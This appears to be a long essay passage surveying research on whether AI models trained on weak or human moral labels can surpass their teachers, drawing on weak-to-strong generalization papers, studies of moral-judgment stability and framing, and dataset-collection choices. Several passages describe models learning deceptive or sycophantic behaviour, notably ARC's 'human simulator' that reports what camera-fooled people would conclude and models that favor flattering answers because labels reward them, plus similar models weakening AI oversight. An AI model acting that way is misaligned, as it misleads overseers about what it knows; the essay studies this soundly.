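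Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out what happens then. If the student would have an error of *A* even with perfect labels, then in the flat-surface case

student's error = *A* + inherited part of the teacher's error

When *A* = 2 and the teacher's error is 5, an inherited part of 1 gives the student an error of 3. An inherited part of 4 gives it an error of 6, which is larger than the teacher's.

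The most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one to learn from. If one supervisor has an error of 3 and the student inherits all of it, the student ends up worse than if it had learned from a supervisor with an error of 5 and inherited only 1. In a simulation that Li and Cai built to have structured errors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction. They leave open how often this happens in practice.

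*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) identifies three other ways a student can improve on its teacher, using simple mathematical models. The student can smooth out noise that the teacher fitted too closely. Its built-in preference for certain solutions can happen to suit the task better than the teacher's. It can also learn a task's easy features from the teacher while keeping harder ones from its own earlier training, which the teacher could not have supplied. The third offers the most hope for correcting a shared moral error, since the student would contribute something its teachers lack, but its earlier training must already have taught it the right features.

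### Teachers who have seen too few unusual cases

Most photographs of cows show a pasture and most photographs of camels show a desert, so a model can do well by looking at the background. It will then mistake a cow on sand for a camel. Researchers call such a misleading pattern a *spurious correlation*. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied whether a student can outperform a teacher whose training data contained one.

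One study found that whether a student outperforms its teacher depends on the share of unusual cases, such as cows on sand, in both the data that trained the teacher and the data the teacher labels for the student. In a simplified mathematical model, the student always outperforms its teacher if the two shares are equal and there are enough labels, even if unusual cases are rare in both datasets. If the shares differ, the student's gain tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows, and adding more labels may not restore it.

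The teacher's background-related errors largely cancel out across the mix of cases it was trained on. A student that represents backgrounds differently learns roughly the teacher's average verdict across the backgrounds in its own data, so it benefits from this cancellation only if its data has a similar mix.

Their formulas allow a worked case. Suppose unusual cases made up 40% of the teacher's training data and make up half of the test. For one choice of the other quantities, the teacher's error is 2.2. A student whose data also contain 40% unusual cases has an error of 1.0, but a student whose data contain only 10% has an error of 2.8 and does worse than the teacher. (These figures assume that the teacher and student represent backgrounds in unrelated ways.)

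Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in four image collections, including one where the type of bird was correlated with the background and another where age was correlated with gender. When the teacher had learned from imbalanced data, its students outperformed it on all four collections if their own data had the same imbalance. As the researchers made the students' data more balanced, these gains shrank and the students became less accurate. Balancing the students' data did help when the teacher had learned from balanced data.

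Their remedy retrains the student on the examples where it is most confident, using a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On the bird images, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose by a relative 21%. With an imbalanced teacher, though, the confident examples included fewer unusual cases, so part of the method's success came from leaving out cases that the teacher judged badly.

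These results are encouraging, but only about a mild kind of bias. The teacher in the mathematical model learned from labels that were correct apart from random noise, but it saw too few unusual cases to judge them well. Enough labels would eliminate its errors. They resemble the errors of a person who has seldom had to think about some kind of case, rather than those of a community that has thought about it often and agrees on the wrong verdict.

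### When the student starts out biased too

A language model has absorbed many opinions before it is trained on moral labels, and some are mistaken. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) analyze a student whose starting point and labels are both biased. They prove that, in their framework, ordinary training on weak labels is not *consistent*, meaning the student doesn't approach the correct answer however much data it gets.

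Suppose the correct rating of an act is 10, the pretrained model would give it 14 and the teachers' labels average 12. Training produces a rating between 12 and 14, so it can't reach 10. If the labels averaged 8 instead, giving them two thirds of the weight would produce exactly 10, but the data don't show which weight to choose.

Somerstep and colleagues also examine *label refinement*, in which the strong model sees some of the weak labels as examples and then writes new labels. Their framework treats a pretrained model as a mixture of "concepts," such as different personas. The model gives good answers for each concept but uses the concepts in the wrong proportions. The weak labels favor the right concept but express it badly. Refinement shifts the model toward the right concept, but in general the wrong ones keep some weight, so some error remains however much data there is.

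They then describe an idealized procedure that is consistent. It separates the model's concepts, uses the weak labels only to identify the concept they most resemble, and trains the student on the strong model's own version of that concept. They tried the three approaches by teaching a persona to GPT-4o-mini, with labels from smaller models:

- Ordinary training on the weak labels made its answers less accurate.
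- Refinement kept them accurate but transferred the persona only partly.
- The idealized procedure, in a simplified form, transferred the persona and kept the answers accurate.

Applied to morality, the procedure would use people's verdicts to pick out a moral outlook, which the student could then apply more carefully than people do. This would correct the teachers' errors only if the model has already learned the right outlook and the flawed labels resemble it more than any other. Suppose people care equally about all preventable harm but judge omissions too leniently. Their labels might most resemble an outlook that excuses omissions, and the student would then learn to make the same mistake more consistently.

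### What disagreement among supervisors leaves out

Comparing several supervisors' ratings can show that somebody is wrong, but it can't detect an error they all share. Suppose three teachers rate an act 7, 8 and 9. If the correct rating is 8, their errors are −1, 0 and 1. If it is 5, their errors are 2, 3 and 4. The differences between the teachers are the same in both cases, because subtracting one rating from another cancels any error they share.

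Li and Cai prove that this limit remains even with unlimited unlabeled cases and any number of trained students. They also show that it affects practical decisions, such as how much weight to give each supervisor. In their example, two supervisors and their students behave identically in two possible worlds that differ only in what is true. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels drops the same component of that supervisor's ratings in both worlds. In one world, that component was correct, so the student's error is 1 unit higher than the supervisor's. In the other, it was mistaken, so the student's error is 3 units lower.

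Without correct labels, any method of deciding whether this student is better than its supervisor will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. In the earlier omission example, the labels fit two different truths. Here the student's departures from its labels also fit two different truths, so a model's disagreement with its teachers is not evidence that it has corrected them.

However, the missing information can be small. Li and Cai show that the number of anchor labels needed to weight the supervisors well depends on how many independent differences between the candidate students remain unresolved. There are always fewer of these than supervisors, however large the student is. In simulations of a related task, deciding which supervisors' students improve on them, about 100 anchor labels were enough when the question to settle was the same for every supervisor, but 749 were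 needed when it was different for each of 256 supervisors.

The results apply to squared error and to students that learn in a linear way, and all the experiments used artificial data. The results also depend on the anchor labels being correct apart from random noise, so they don't cover anchors that share the supervisors' mistake.

### Why human mistakes may be easy to copy

In most weak-to-strong experiments the supervisor is a small language model, whose mistakes may be unlike those of the student. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much this matters. Their measure of similarity is the extent to which two models agree beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect. If two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of the questions. If they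 actually agree on 91%, they have covered half of the distance from 82% to 100%, so their similarity is 0.5. (The full measure also takes the models' confidence into account.)

Across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. This correlation doesn't prove that dissimilarity caused the gains, but it fits the mathematical results. Liu and colleagues, for example, found larger gains when teacher and student represent the groups differently.

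Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of language models become more alike as the models become more capable, which makes it harder to use one model to check another. In one comparison, a model acting as judge scored a smaller model from its own family at 71% and a model from another family at 67%, although the model from the other family did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% compared with 41%).

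A student that learned from human writing may resemble its human teachers in the same unhelpful way. Human moral mistakes appear throughout a strong model's training text, along with the excuses people make for them, while little of that text describes the peculiar mistakes of a small language model. To predict the next word in an argument about who deserves help, a model has to learn what different kinds of people tend to say. It can therefore probably represent "what most people would say about this case" before anyone fine-tunes it on moral labels. In the terms used above, many human errors would belong to the inherited part.

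**The human simulator.** The Alignment Research Center's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* illustrates this worry with a model that predicts what security cameras will show. Someone may tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine on screen. The model may contain the information that this has happened, and the problem is to train it to report that information.

*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two things the training might produce. A *direct translator* would convert the model's own picture of events into terms people understand. A *human simulator* would report what a person would conclude from the camera images. The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so correct labels can't distinguish them. When people are fooled, only the human simulator matches the labels.

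Ordinary training therefore favors the human simulator if the labels contain predictable mistakes. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong. A student that knows only the correct answers does best by giving each one a probability of 80%, for an average cross-entropy loss of 0.50. A student that can also predict which cases people get wrong can lower its loss by repeating those mistakes, and the loss approaches zero as its predictions improve.

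ARC's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding a model for answers that are hard to predict, on the theory that a human simulator would be too predictable. But a human simulator can earn this reward by choosing at random among the stories that fit what people can see, which makes its answers more varied but no more truthful. A moral learner rewarded for disagreeing with its teachers could likewise disagree more often without correcting their errors.

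The cameras had either been tampered with or not, but people dispute whether moral facts exist. One version of the problem arises either way. A model might be able to predict what its teachers would conclude if they were better informed, but training on their actual verdicts would reward it for predicting those verdicts instead.

A Bayesian learner considers several hypotheses about how the labels arise and shifts its belief toward those that predict the labels best. A strong student doesn't necessarily end up as an exact copy of its weak teacher, even though it presumably has all the teacher's hypotheses. For example, a teacher torn between the rules that lying is always wrong and that it never is might pick one at random for each case. The student may have a hypothesis for each rule but none that mixes them in this way. It might need to be much more powerful than its teacher before it can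 represent the teacher's confusion.

Once the student has a hypothesis that matches the teacher, enough labels will lead it to imitate the teacher, even if it initially favors the truth. Suppose the student starts out believing, at odds of 1,000 to 1, that the labels follow a correct moral rule and not the teacher's habits. Correct labels fit both hypotheses, so they don't change the odds. If each mistaken label doubles the odds in favor of the teacher's habits, ten mistaken labels are enough to make that hypothesis the more likely one, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

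One possible solution is to limit the labels' total influence. If each mistaken label counted half as much as the one before, together they could shift the odds by at most a factor of four, and the odds would still favor the correct rule by at least 250 to 1. Early stopping has a roughly similar effect. But any such limit also reduces what the student can learn from correct labels. It protects the student's initial beliefs whether or not they are true, so a student that began with its culture's prejudices would keep them.

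### Would larger students copy people less?

The best evidence on the other side is the finding, mentioned earlier, that larger students copied weak supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues report that the trend was especially strong on questions the supervisor had got wrong, and that it also appeared in the student's probabilities, not just its verdicts. They mention earlier research in which networks had surprising difficulty reproducing other networks' predictions, even when large enough to do so.

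One explanation is that a larger model represents the task more clearly. The correct answer is then the easiest pattern for it to find in the labels, and the supervisor's mistakes appear as scattered exceptions. This could also apply to human teachers, because human writing contains corrections, such as arguments against slavery and research on bias, as well as mistakes. A large model may have learned both that people rate flattering answers higher and that flattery doesn't make an answer better.

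But a student can know that something is a mistake and still copy it. If people's labels reward flattery, a model that understands this can predict the labels better by favoring flattering answers. Its understanding would help correct the labels only if training rewarded something other than matching them, or if training ended before the student learned to use that understanding to imitate them.

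A larger model may know more about the subject, which makes it less likely to copy its teachers' errors, but it may also know more about its teachers, which makes their errors easier to copy. The first effect seems to have been stronger in the experiments with small supervisors, perhaps because the students had little chance to learn what errors small models make. Burns and colleagues expect future models to imitate human supervisors more easily, so they don't assume that the trend will continue.

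The trend is most likely to carry over to human lapses that follow no pattern, which a student of any size has trouble predicting. It is least likely to carry over to mistakes that people make often, defend in writing and repeat in their labels. Testing this would mean training models of different sizes on the same human labels and counting how often each repeats the known mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest a similar check, in which third graders would supervise the strongest models. Adults could mark the children's mistakes in arithmetic or reading, but a test on moral questions would need examiners who don't share the teachers' errors.

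## How much human moral error is random, and how much is shared?

Students drop their teachers' random mistakes, but they tend to keep a predictable mistake if most labels for that kind of case repeat it. How much this helps with morality depends on how much of human moral error is random. Psychologists can measure the random part by asking the same person the same question twice, even if they don't know the right answer. They can't measure shared error this way, because someone who consistently makes the same mistake gives the same answer both times.

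### How often people reverse their own verdicts

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. Participants rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). About a week later they rated the same acts again, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognize. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale, reversing the verdict. The reversal rate ranged from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas, and more than half of the participants reversed at least one verdict. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found that people's answers to general moral statements were about as stable as their verdicts on dilemmas.

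A reversal rate overstates how often individual verdicts are random lapses. Suppose a person has a settled view of a case but reports the opposite with probability *r* each time they are asked. If they are asked twice, their answers differ when exactly one is a lapse, which happens with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*). A reversal rate of 14% therefore implies that about 8% of verdicts are lapses, and a rate of 20% implies about 11%. Both figures are far below one half, so a student with enough similar cases could average these lapses out.

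Some reversals might be changes of mind rather than lapses. To check, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 241 of the participants a third time. A change of mind that rests on reasons should usually last, but people who had reversed a verdict had about five times the odds of reversing again. Only about 19% of the reversals came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking about a scenario or discussing it.

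*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), however, describes interviews about who should receive a donated kidney, in which some participants revised their opinions while explaining them. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of them changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter. A method that treated each person's two answers as noisy reports of one fixed view would discard the effect of that reflection.

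Random lapses are also much more common on some questions than on others. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of two experiments, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the choices appeared twice in every session. Participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three choices where nearly everyone agreed, compared with 86% to 88% on the three controversial ones. They could take back each choice in a pop-up window but did so less than 2% of the time, so they seldom saw their answers as slips.

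These figures allow a rough estimate of how much moral disagreement is random. On one controversial choice, participants split 53% to 47%, so two answers from different people differ about half the time. The published averages imply that two answers from the same person differ about one time in five. About two fifths of the disagreement therefore comes from people being inconsistent with themselves, and the rest comes from lasting differences between people. The other two controversial choices give similar results. A student can average out the inconsistency. The lasting differences may be teacher-specific errors or legitimate differences in what people value.

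Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study of the same kind, with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants answered a repeated choice inconsistently between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The models differed more when the sessions were further apart, so some people's standards were drifting. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, perhaps because they were tired of the task or had settled on what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that an AI system trained on these choices could follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average or none of them, and that the right option depends on why the preference changed.

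### Shifting an average or changing the majority

Psychologists usually report how far a factor moves people's average rating. But a student that learns the most common verdict is misled only if the factor leads most people to the wrong verdict.

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, estimates the average difference at 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide margin of uncertainty (0.14 to 0.77). The difference was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. The meta-analysis found some signs of publication bias, where studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, but the effect remained after most corrections for this. Jamison, Yay and Feldman replicated the bias for morality and blame in *Action-inaction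 asymmetries in moral scenarios*.

If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.45 means that a random person who judged the action will be harsher than a random person who judged the omission about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. This doesn't tell us how many people would call the omission acceptable. Someone may think it less bad to let a coworker eat contaminated food than to serve it to them, and still label both as wrong. When the only labels are "wrong" and "acceptable," the bias changes a label only if it is enough to change the verdict from one to the other.

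Proportions are more informative here than averages. All but the last two rows of the table come from Demaree-Cotton (2014), *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, which collected proportions from experiments that changed the order or wording of moral scenarios. The last two rows come from Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, which tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

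| Verdict | What the researchers varied | Share who gave the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving a friend is worse than deceiving a stranger | Stranger first / friend first | 88% / 66% |
| Diverting a runaway trolley, so that it kills one person instead of five, is acceptable | This case first / pushing a man in front of the trolley first | 94% / 78% |
| An act is worse than an omission (first comparison) | Omission first / act first | 80% / 50% |
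| An act is worse than an omission (second comparison) | Omission first / act first | 66% / 39% |
| The riskier rescue plan is preferable (philosophers) | "Will die" / "will be saved" | 79% / 32% |
| The riskier rescue plan is preferable (others) | "Will die" / "will be saved" | 83% / 43% |

The order of the stories changes only the size of the majority in the first two rows, but it reverses the majority's verdict in the last three. The second comparison between acts and omissions is especially relevant because a student could learn from its labels either that acts are worse than omissions or that they are not, depending on which story its teachers read first.

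The order in which people see moral cases can change how they judge them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants to rate trolley cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating for diverting the trolley was 3.2 when participants saw that case first and 4.2 when they had just judged a case of killing someone more directly. This difference of 0.62 standard deviations moved the average from mildly good to just past neutral. Order also changed how bad participants thought it was to push a man into the trolley's path, but the average was at least 5.2 in either order, which is clearly on the bad side.

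Philosophers showed order effects about as large as everyone else's, even if they said they were experts on these cases or had held stable opinions about them. A forced delay, with instructions to consider other ways of describing the case, did not reduce these effects. Replacing crowd workers with philosophers will not remove an error that experts share with everyone else.

**Wording.** The rescue plans in the table's last two rows are for a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One plan saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving all 800. Most participants chose the certain plan when the question gave the number who would be saved, and the gamble when it gave the number who would die. If the two descriptions are equivalent and one plan is better, the majority must be wrong under one of the wordings. The experiment can therefore reveal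 a shared error without an answer key, but not which wording produced it.

Neither condition is certain to hold. Both plans save 200 people on average, so someone might reasonably think them equally good and choose either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also discuss Mandel's (2014) suggestion that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200," which would make the certain plan better under that wording. They reply that this reading should have affected answers to the second scenario in the same way, but those answers moved toward the pattern of the opposite wording, which participants had just seen.

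*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments on this kind of change in wording, with almost 50,000 participants in total. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for publication bias. It was about as large for students as for other people, and for online experiments as for those in person. The effect therefore appears to be real and widespread, but smaller than the published studies suggest.

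Other supposed biases have failed this kind of check. Some psychologists thought that a disgusting smell or taste made people's moral judgments harsher. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* combined 50 estimates and found an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which disappeared after a correction for publication bias.

### Does a change of frame affect only one verdict in five?

Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without further support. Demaree-Cotton replies that the effects are too small to show this. If 88% of people give a verdict when the cases are presented in one order and 66% give it in the other, the order appears to determine the verdict for 22% of people, and the other 78% would have given the same answer either way. Across the significant effects that Demaree-Cotton collected, an average of 80% of verdicts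 would stay the same if the framing changed. Verdicts on everyday moral questions might be even more stable, because most of these experiments used unusual dilemmas on which people have no strong opinions.

McDonald and colleagues object that this calculation misuses experiments in which each person sees only one frame. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, likewise argue that such experiments can't establish how many individuals a frame affects. The difference between two groups shows only the net change. In the example, a new order might lead some people to give up the verdict and others to adopt it, which would partly cancel out. The figures are consistent with anywhere from 22% to 46% of verdicts changing, so at most 78% are stable.

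Even if we accept the 80% figure, framing errors are about as common as random lapses. If changing the frame would reverse 20% of verdicts, and each of these is right under only one of the two frames, then framing makes about 10% of verdicts wrong on average. In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow adds that a frame can change how strongly people hold a view without changing the view itself. This would affect a student trained on ratings more than one trained on yes-or-no labels.

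The 80% figure measures consistency, which is its main limitation as evidence on whether a student could correct its teachers. A prejudice that people express under every wording and in every order would count as perfectly reliable. Framing experiments can detect only shared errors that depend on how a question is presented. These errors are also the easiest to reduce, since whoever collects the labels can vary the order and wording. If half of the philosophers' labels had come from each version of the rescue question, 55.5% would have favored the gamble, close to an even split. But a student that can tell the wordings apart could still learn a different answer for each.

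### Favoring one's own side and neglecting numbers

People tend to favor members of their own group. In experiments from around 1970, the psychologist Henri Tajfel divided schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they supposedly preferred, and the boys still gave more money to their own group. A 2014 meta-analysis of 212 results by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu found that people cooperated about 0.32 standard deviations more with their own group. But these studies measured behavior, and a person may favor their own group without judging that it deserves more.

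Whether a student learns this bias depends mainly on who supplies the labels. Suppose people from two groups judge evenly matched disputes between their members, and everyone sides with their own group 70% of the time. If the groups supply equal numbers of labels, the bias cancels and the labels split evenly. If one group supplies 80% of the labels, 62% of all labels favor that group (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), and a student that learns the most common verdict would side with that group every time.

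An experiment in Demaree-Cotton's collection shows how such cancellation can happen. In its scenario, a visitor can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 53% said that a visitor called Jim would be obligated to shoot, but only 19% said so when the visitor was "you." Philosophers leaned the other way, with 9% for Jim and 36% for "you." In an equal mix of the two groups, the figures would be 31% and 27.5%, so the two effects would nearly cancel. Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a bias, because people know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's.

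People also tend to give too little weight to how many are affected. In a study from the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

People can give more weight to the number of lives saved when they see two cases together. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 participants in total. When people judged one case at a time, they rated killing someone directly to save many others as worse than killing someone indirectly to save a few. When they compared the two cases side by side, the ranking reversed. The two rankings can't both be right. The side-by-side ranking isn't necessarily the correct one, since a comparison may draw too much attention to numbers. But a dataset of single scenarios may teach a student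 a different ranking from a dataset of pairs, even if the same people label both.

### Are these really errors?

*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of this research, points out that calling a factor morally irrelevant is itself a moral claim. Almost nobody thinks the order of two stories affects whether an act is wrong. The other effects are more controversial. Many people believe they owe more to their friends and families than to strangers, and would regard someone who disagreed as cold.

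Philosophers disagree most about omissions. James Rachels argued in 1975 that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. He imagined two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other comes in to do the same, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the second man behaved just as badly as the first. If he was right, people who judge omissions more leniently must be responding to something else, such as the worse motives that usually accompany killing.

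Warren Quinn defended the distinction in 1989. He argued that people's rights against being harmed must be stronger than their rights to be helped. Otherwise, others could use a person's body or life whenever this did more good overall, so neither would really belong to that person. On this view, Rachels's example shows only that the distinction makes little difference when both men are so wicked. It may still matter in other cases, such as killing one patient to save five.

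A vote among experts would not resolve this. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012, cited by Demaree-Cotton) found that 56% of philosophy PhDs who specialized in ethics agreed that it is worse to save people by actively killing someone than by allowing someone to die. Among people outside academia, 44% to 52% agreed, depending on the order of the earlier questions. Both groups are split almost evenly, so if either side is wrong, about half of people make that mistake. A small change in the teachers or the questions could then decide which view the student learns on a particular case.

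A similar dispute is about whether harm is worse as a means than as a side effect. Many people think it is worse to use someone's death to save others than to cause it as a by-product of saving them. *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, a meta-analysis of 101 results from more than 24,000 participants, finds that people judge the two differently on average, although some studies failed to replicate the effect. Philosophers who accept the doctrine of double effect, which draws this distinction, would say these people are noticing something morally important.

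This complicates the argument about machine correction. The shared errors that are easiest to prove are inconsistencies, such as giving different answers when the same question is worded differently. If most people make a mistake consistently, their verdicts on the same case won't contradict each other, and some of them will probably have arguments to defend it.

### When a whole society agreed

Historical cases are the clearest evidence that nearly everyone can make the same moral mistake. In 1958, Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. By 2021, 94% did. If the later view is right, nearly all the labels a national sample gave on this question in 1958 would have been wrong.

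Dissent varied by race. By 1968, Gallup found that 56% of Black Americans approved, compared with 17% of white Americans. Pools of Black and white annotators would therefore have produced opposite majority labels. But Black Americans made up only about a tenth of the population, so a nationally representative pool would still have produced the wrong majority label.

Slavery shows even more clearly how an apparent consensus depends on whose verdicts count. According to the 1860 census, 57% of the people in South Carolina were enslaved. There are no polls of their views, but many enslaved people escaped, rebelled or testified against slavery when they could. Most of the state's inhabitants therefore probably opposed at least their own enslavement, and the near-unanimous support for slavery in its laws and newspapers reflected an error shared among those with the power to record their opinions.

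Some free people objected too, usually in small numbers. Aristotle mentions contemporaries who thought slavery unjust because it rested on force, and he argues against them. In the fourth century AD, the bishop Gregory of Nyssa preached that nobody could own a human being. Four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent a written protest to their fellow Quakers in 1688, but the meetings that received it took no action. The Quakers of Philadelphia did not ban members from owning slaves until 1776.

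Other dissenters kept quiet. Around 1785, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, which was then a capital crime in England. He never published it, and it first appeared in print in 1978. Training a model on everything published in Bentham's lifetime would have left out his opinion.

We can't estimate how common shared moral error is from these cases. We know about them because later generations changed their minds, and nobody can count the mistakes that people haven't yet noticed. But the cases show that only a few percent of those asked may support the correct verdict, and that the people an injustice harms are often among the first to recognize it. Recruiting those people as teachers may help more than collecting more labels from everyone else.

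### What label collection does to the mix

The way researchers build a dataset also affects which errors it contains. ETHICS includes only scenarios on which enough annotators agreed. This filter makes sense if disagreement is a sign of carelessness or ambiguity. We can calculate the effect of such a filter on shared error using the earlier invented example, in which most teachers wrongly excuse omissions and omissions make up 15% of the cases.

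Suppose five people label each case, and the researchers keep only the cases where at least four give the same answer, which becomes the label. They would keep 92% of the ordinary cases and 74% of the omissions.

| | Individual labels | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on ordinary cases | 10% | 0.05% |
| Wrong labels on omissions | 80% | 99% |
| Wrong labels overall | 20.5% | 12.4% |
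| Share of the wrong labels that concern omissions | 59% | 99.6% |

The filter makes the dataset more accurate overall, but nearly all the remaining errors are shared. It also removes almost every correct label on omissions, because those came from the minority. Before filtering, the labels showed that one person in five disagreed.

Filtering removes some shared errors when only a slim majority makes them. If 60% of people get a kind of case wrong, five labelers will reach the required agreement on only 42% of those cases, so the researchers discard more than half. Mistakes that almost everyone makes pass the filter most easily. Labelers with views like those of 1958 would have reached the required agreement on nearly every question about interracial marriage.

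The kidney experiments suggest that a dataset filtered in this way also contains little random error. On the choices where nearly everyone agreed, people contradicted themselves at most 1% of the time. A student trained on such labels would therefore have few random mistakes to correct, and most of the moral mistakes in the labels would be ones its teachers share.

Some datasets keep the disagreement between people's moral judgments. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The final dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts, or about 32 per dilemma. Each verdict is a judgment of whether the behavior was acceptable, with a written explanation. They also give each dilemma a consensus score from 0.5 (an even split) to 1 (complete agreement).

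A student trained on this dataset could learn that 70% of people condemn an act, rather than just that it is wrong. The explanations might also help distinguish dissenters who misread the story from those with a serious objection. But the verdicts come from people who chose to comment on one forum and could read one another's replies, so these commenters may share errors that a more varied group would not.

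Researchers can also keep every annotator's answer and decide later how to combine them. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) analyzed three collections with more than 250,000 annotations, in which people marked whether a text expressed values such as care, fairness or loyalty. They estimated that the average annotator missed about 53% of the texts that expressed a given value. At that rate, a majority vote will tend to miss the same texts, while accepting any single annotator's mark will find more of them but also produce more false alarms. Skorski and Landowska used a version of Dawid and Skene's method, which they started from the assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong. These labels record what a text expresses, not whether an act is wrong, but researchers also have to choose how to combine moral verdicts.

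Even a complete record of everyone's answers mixes two kinds of disagreement. If 30% of annotators call an act acceptable, the same 30% may always think so, or everyone may waver and give that answer 30% of the time. Researchers can separate these possibilities by asking the same people again, as the kidney studies did, but people who build moral datasets usually ask each person only once.

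## Has any model corrected its teachers on moral questions?

Suppose crowd workers label 1,000 moral cases and get 100 wrong. If researchers use these labels as the answer key, a model that repeats every label scores 100%, while a model that is always right scores 90%. A model's score against human labels therefore can't show that it has surpassed the people who supplied them. Researchers need a standard that those people did not supply.

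*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Fifty-two compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. Only 28 checked whether a model's judgments were consistent, and only 10 checked whether a reasonable person could hold its verdicts.

### How a model can label its own data

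Alizadeh and colleagues left human labels out of the training altogether. They wanted to know whether models that had only learned to predict text could already judge moral questions. Their method was Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had introduced for other tasks. ICM searches for a set of labels that predict one another and don't contradict one another. It scores each set as follows:

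score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To measure mutual predictability, ICM hides one label, shows the model all the others and records the probability the model gives to the hidden one. It does this for every example and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. The sum is high when the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model recognizes. Contradictions are labels that break simple logical rules, such as the rule that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. Without such rules, a model can often get a high score by giving every example the same label. α sets how much predictability counts.

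A thousand yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, so ICM can't score them all. It searches step by step instead:

1. Give random labels to a few examples (usually eight) and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, or return to one that already has a label.
3. Show the model the current labels and choose the label it considers most probable for this example.
4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the best score.
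5. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only with some probability, which is smaller for larger drops and later in the search.
6. Return to step 2.

The search can recover from a bad start because it can revisit old labels. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong on a test about common misconceptions, accuracy fell only moderately.

The paper illustrates the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests that check it, and cheating on the tests is more harmless than writing correct code. The rule against contradictions leaves four possible sets of labels. Two are incoherent because they treat dishonesty as harmful in one pair and harmless in the other. In the remaining two, honest conduct is either always the more harmless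 option or always the less harmless one. Each of these follows a single rule, so coherence alone can't decide between them. The model favors the sensible one because of what it learned from human writing.

A moral error can also follow a single rule. In the earlier omission example, labels that excuse every harmful omission predict one another about as well as labels that condemn them all. Suppose the model, after seeing the other labels, gives each omission's label a probability of 95% under the lenient set and 90% under the strict set. The lenient set then scores higher, whether or not leniency is correct. ICM can remove mistakes that don't fit the pattern of the other labels, but a prejudice that people apply consistently is part of that pattern.

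### Where this method has beaten people

Wen and colleagues did find one task where ICM clearly outperformed human judges. The task was to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60% of the time on the test set. A model using ICM's labels was right about 80% of the time, roughly the same as a model using correct labels. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the answer key didn't depend on the annotators.

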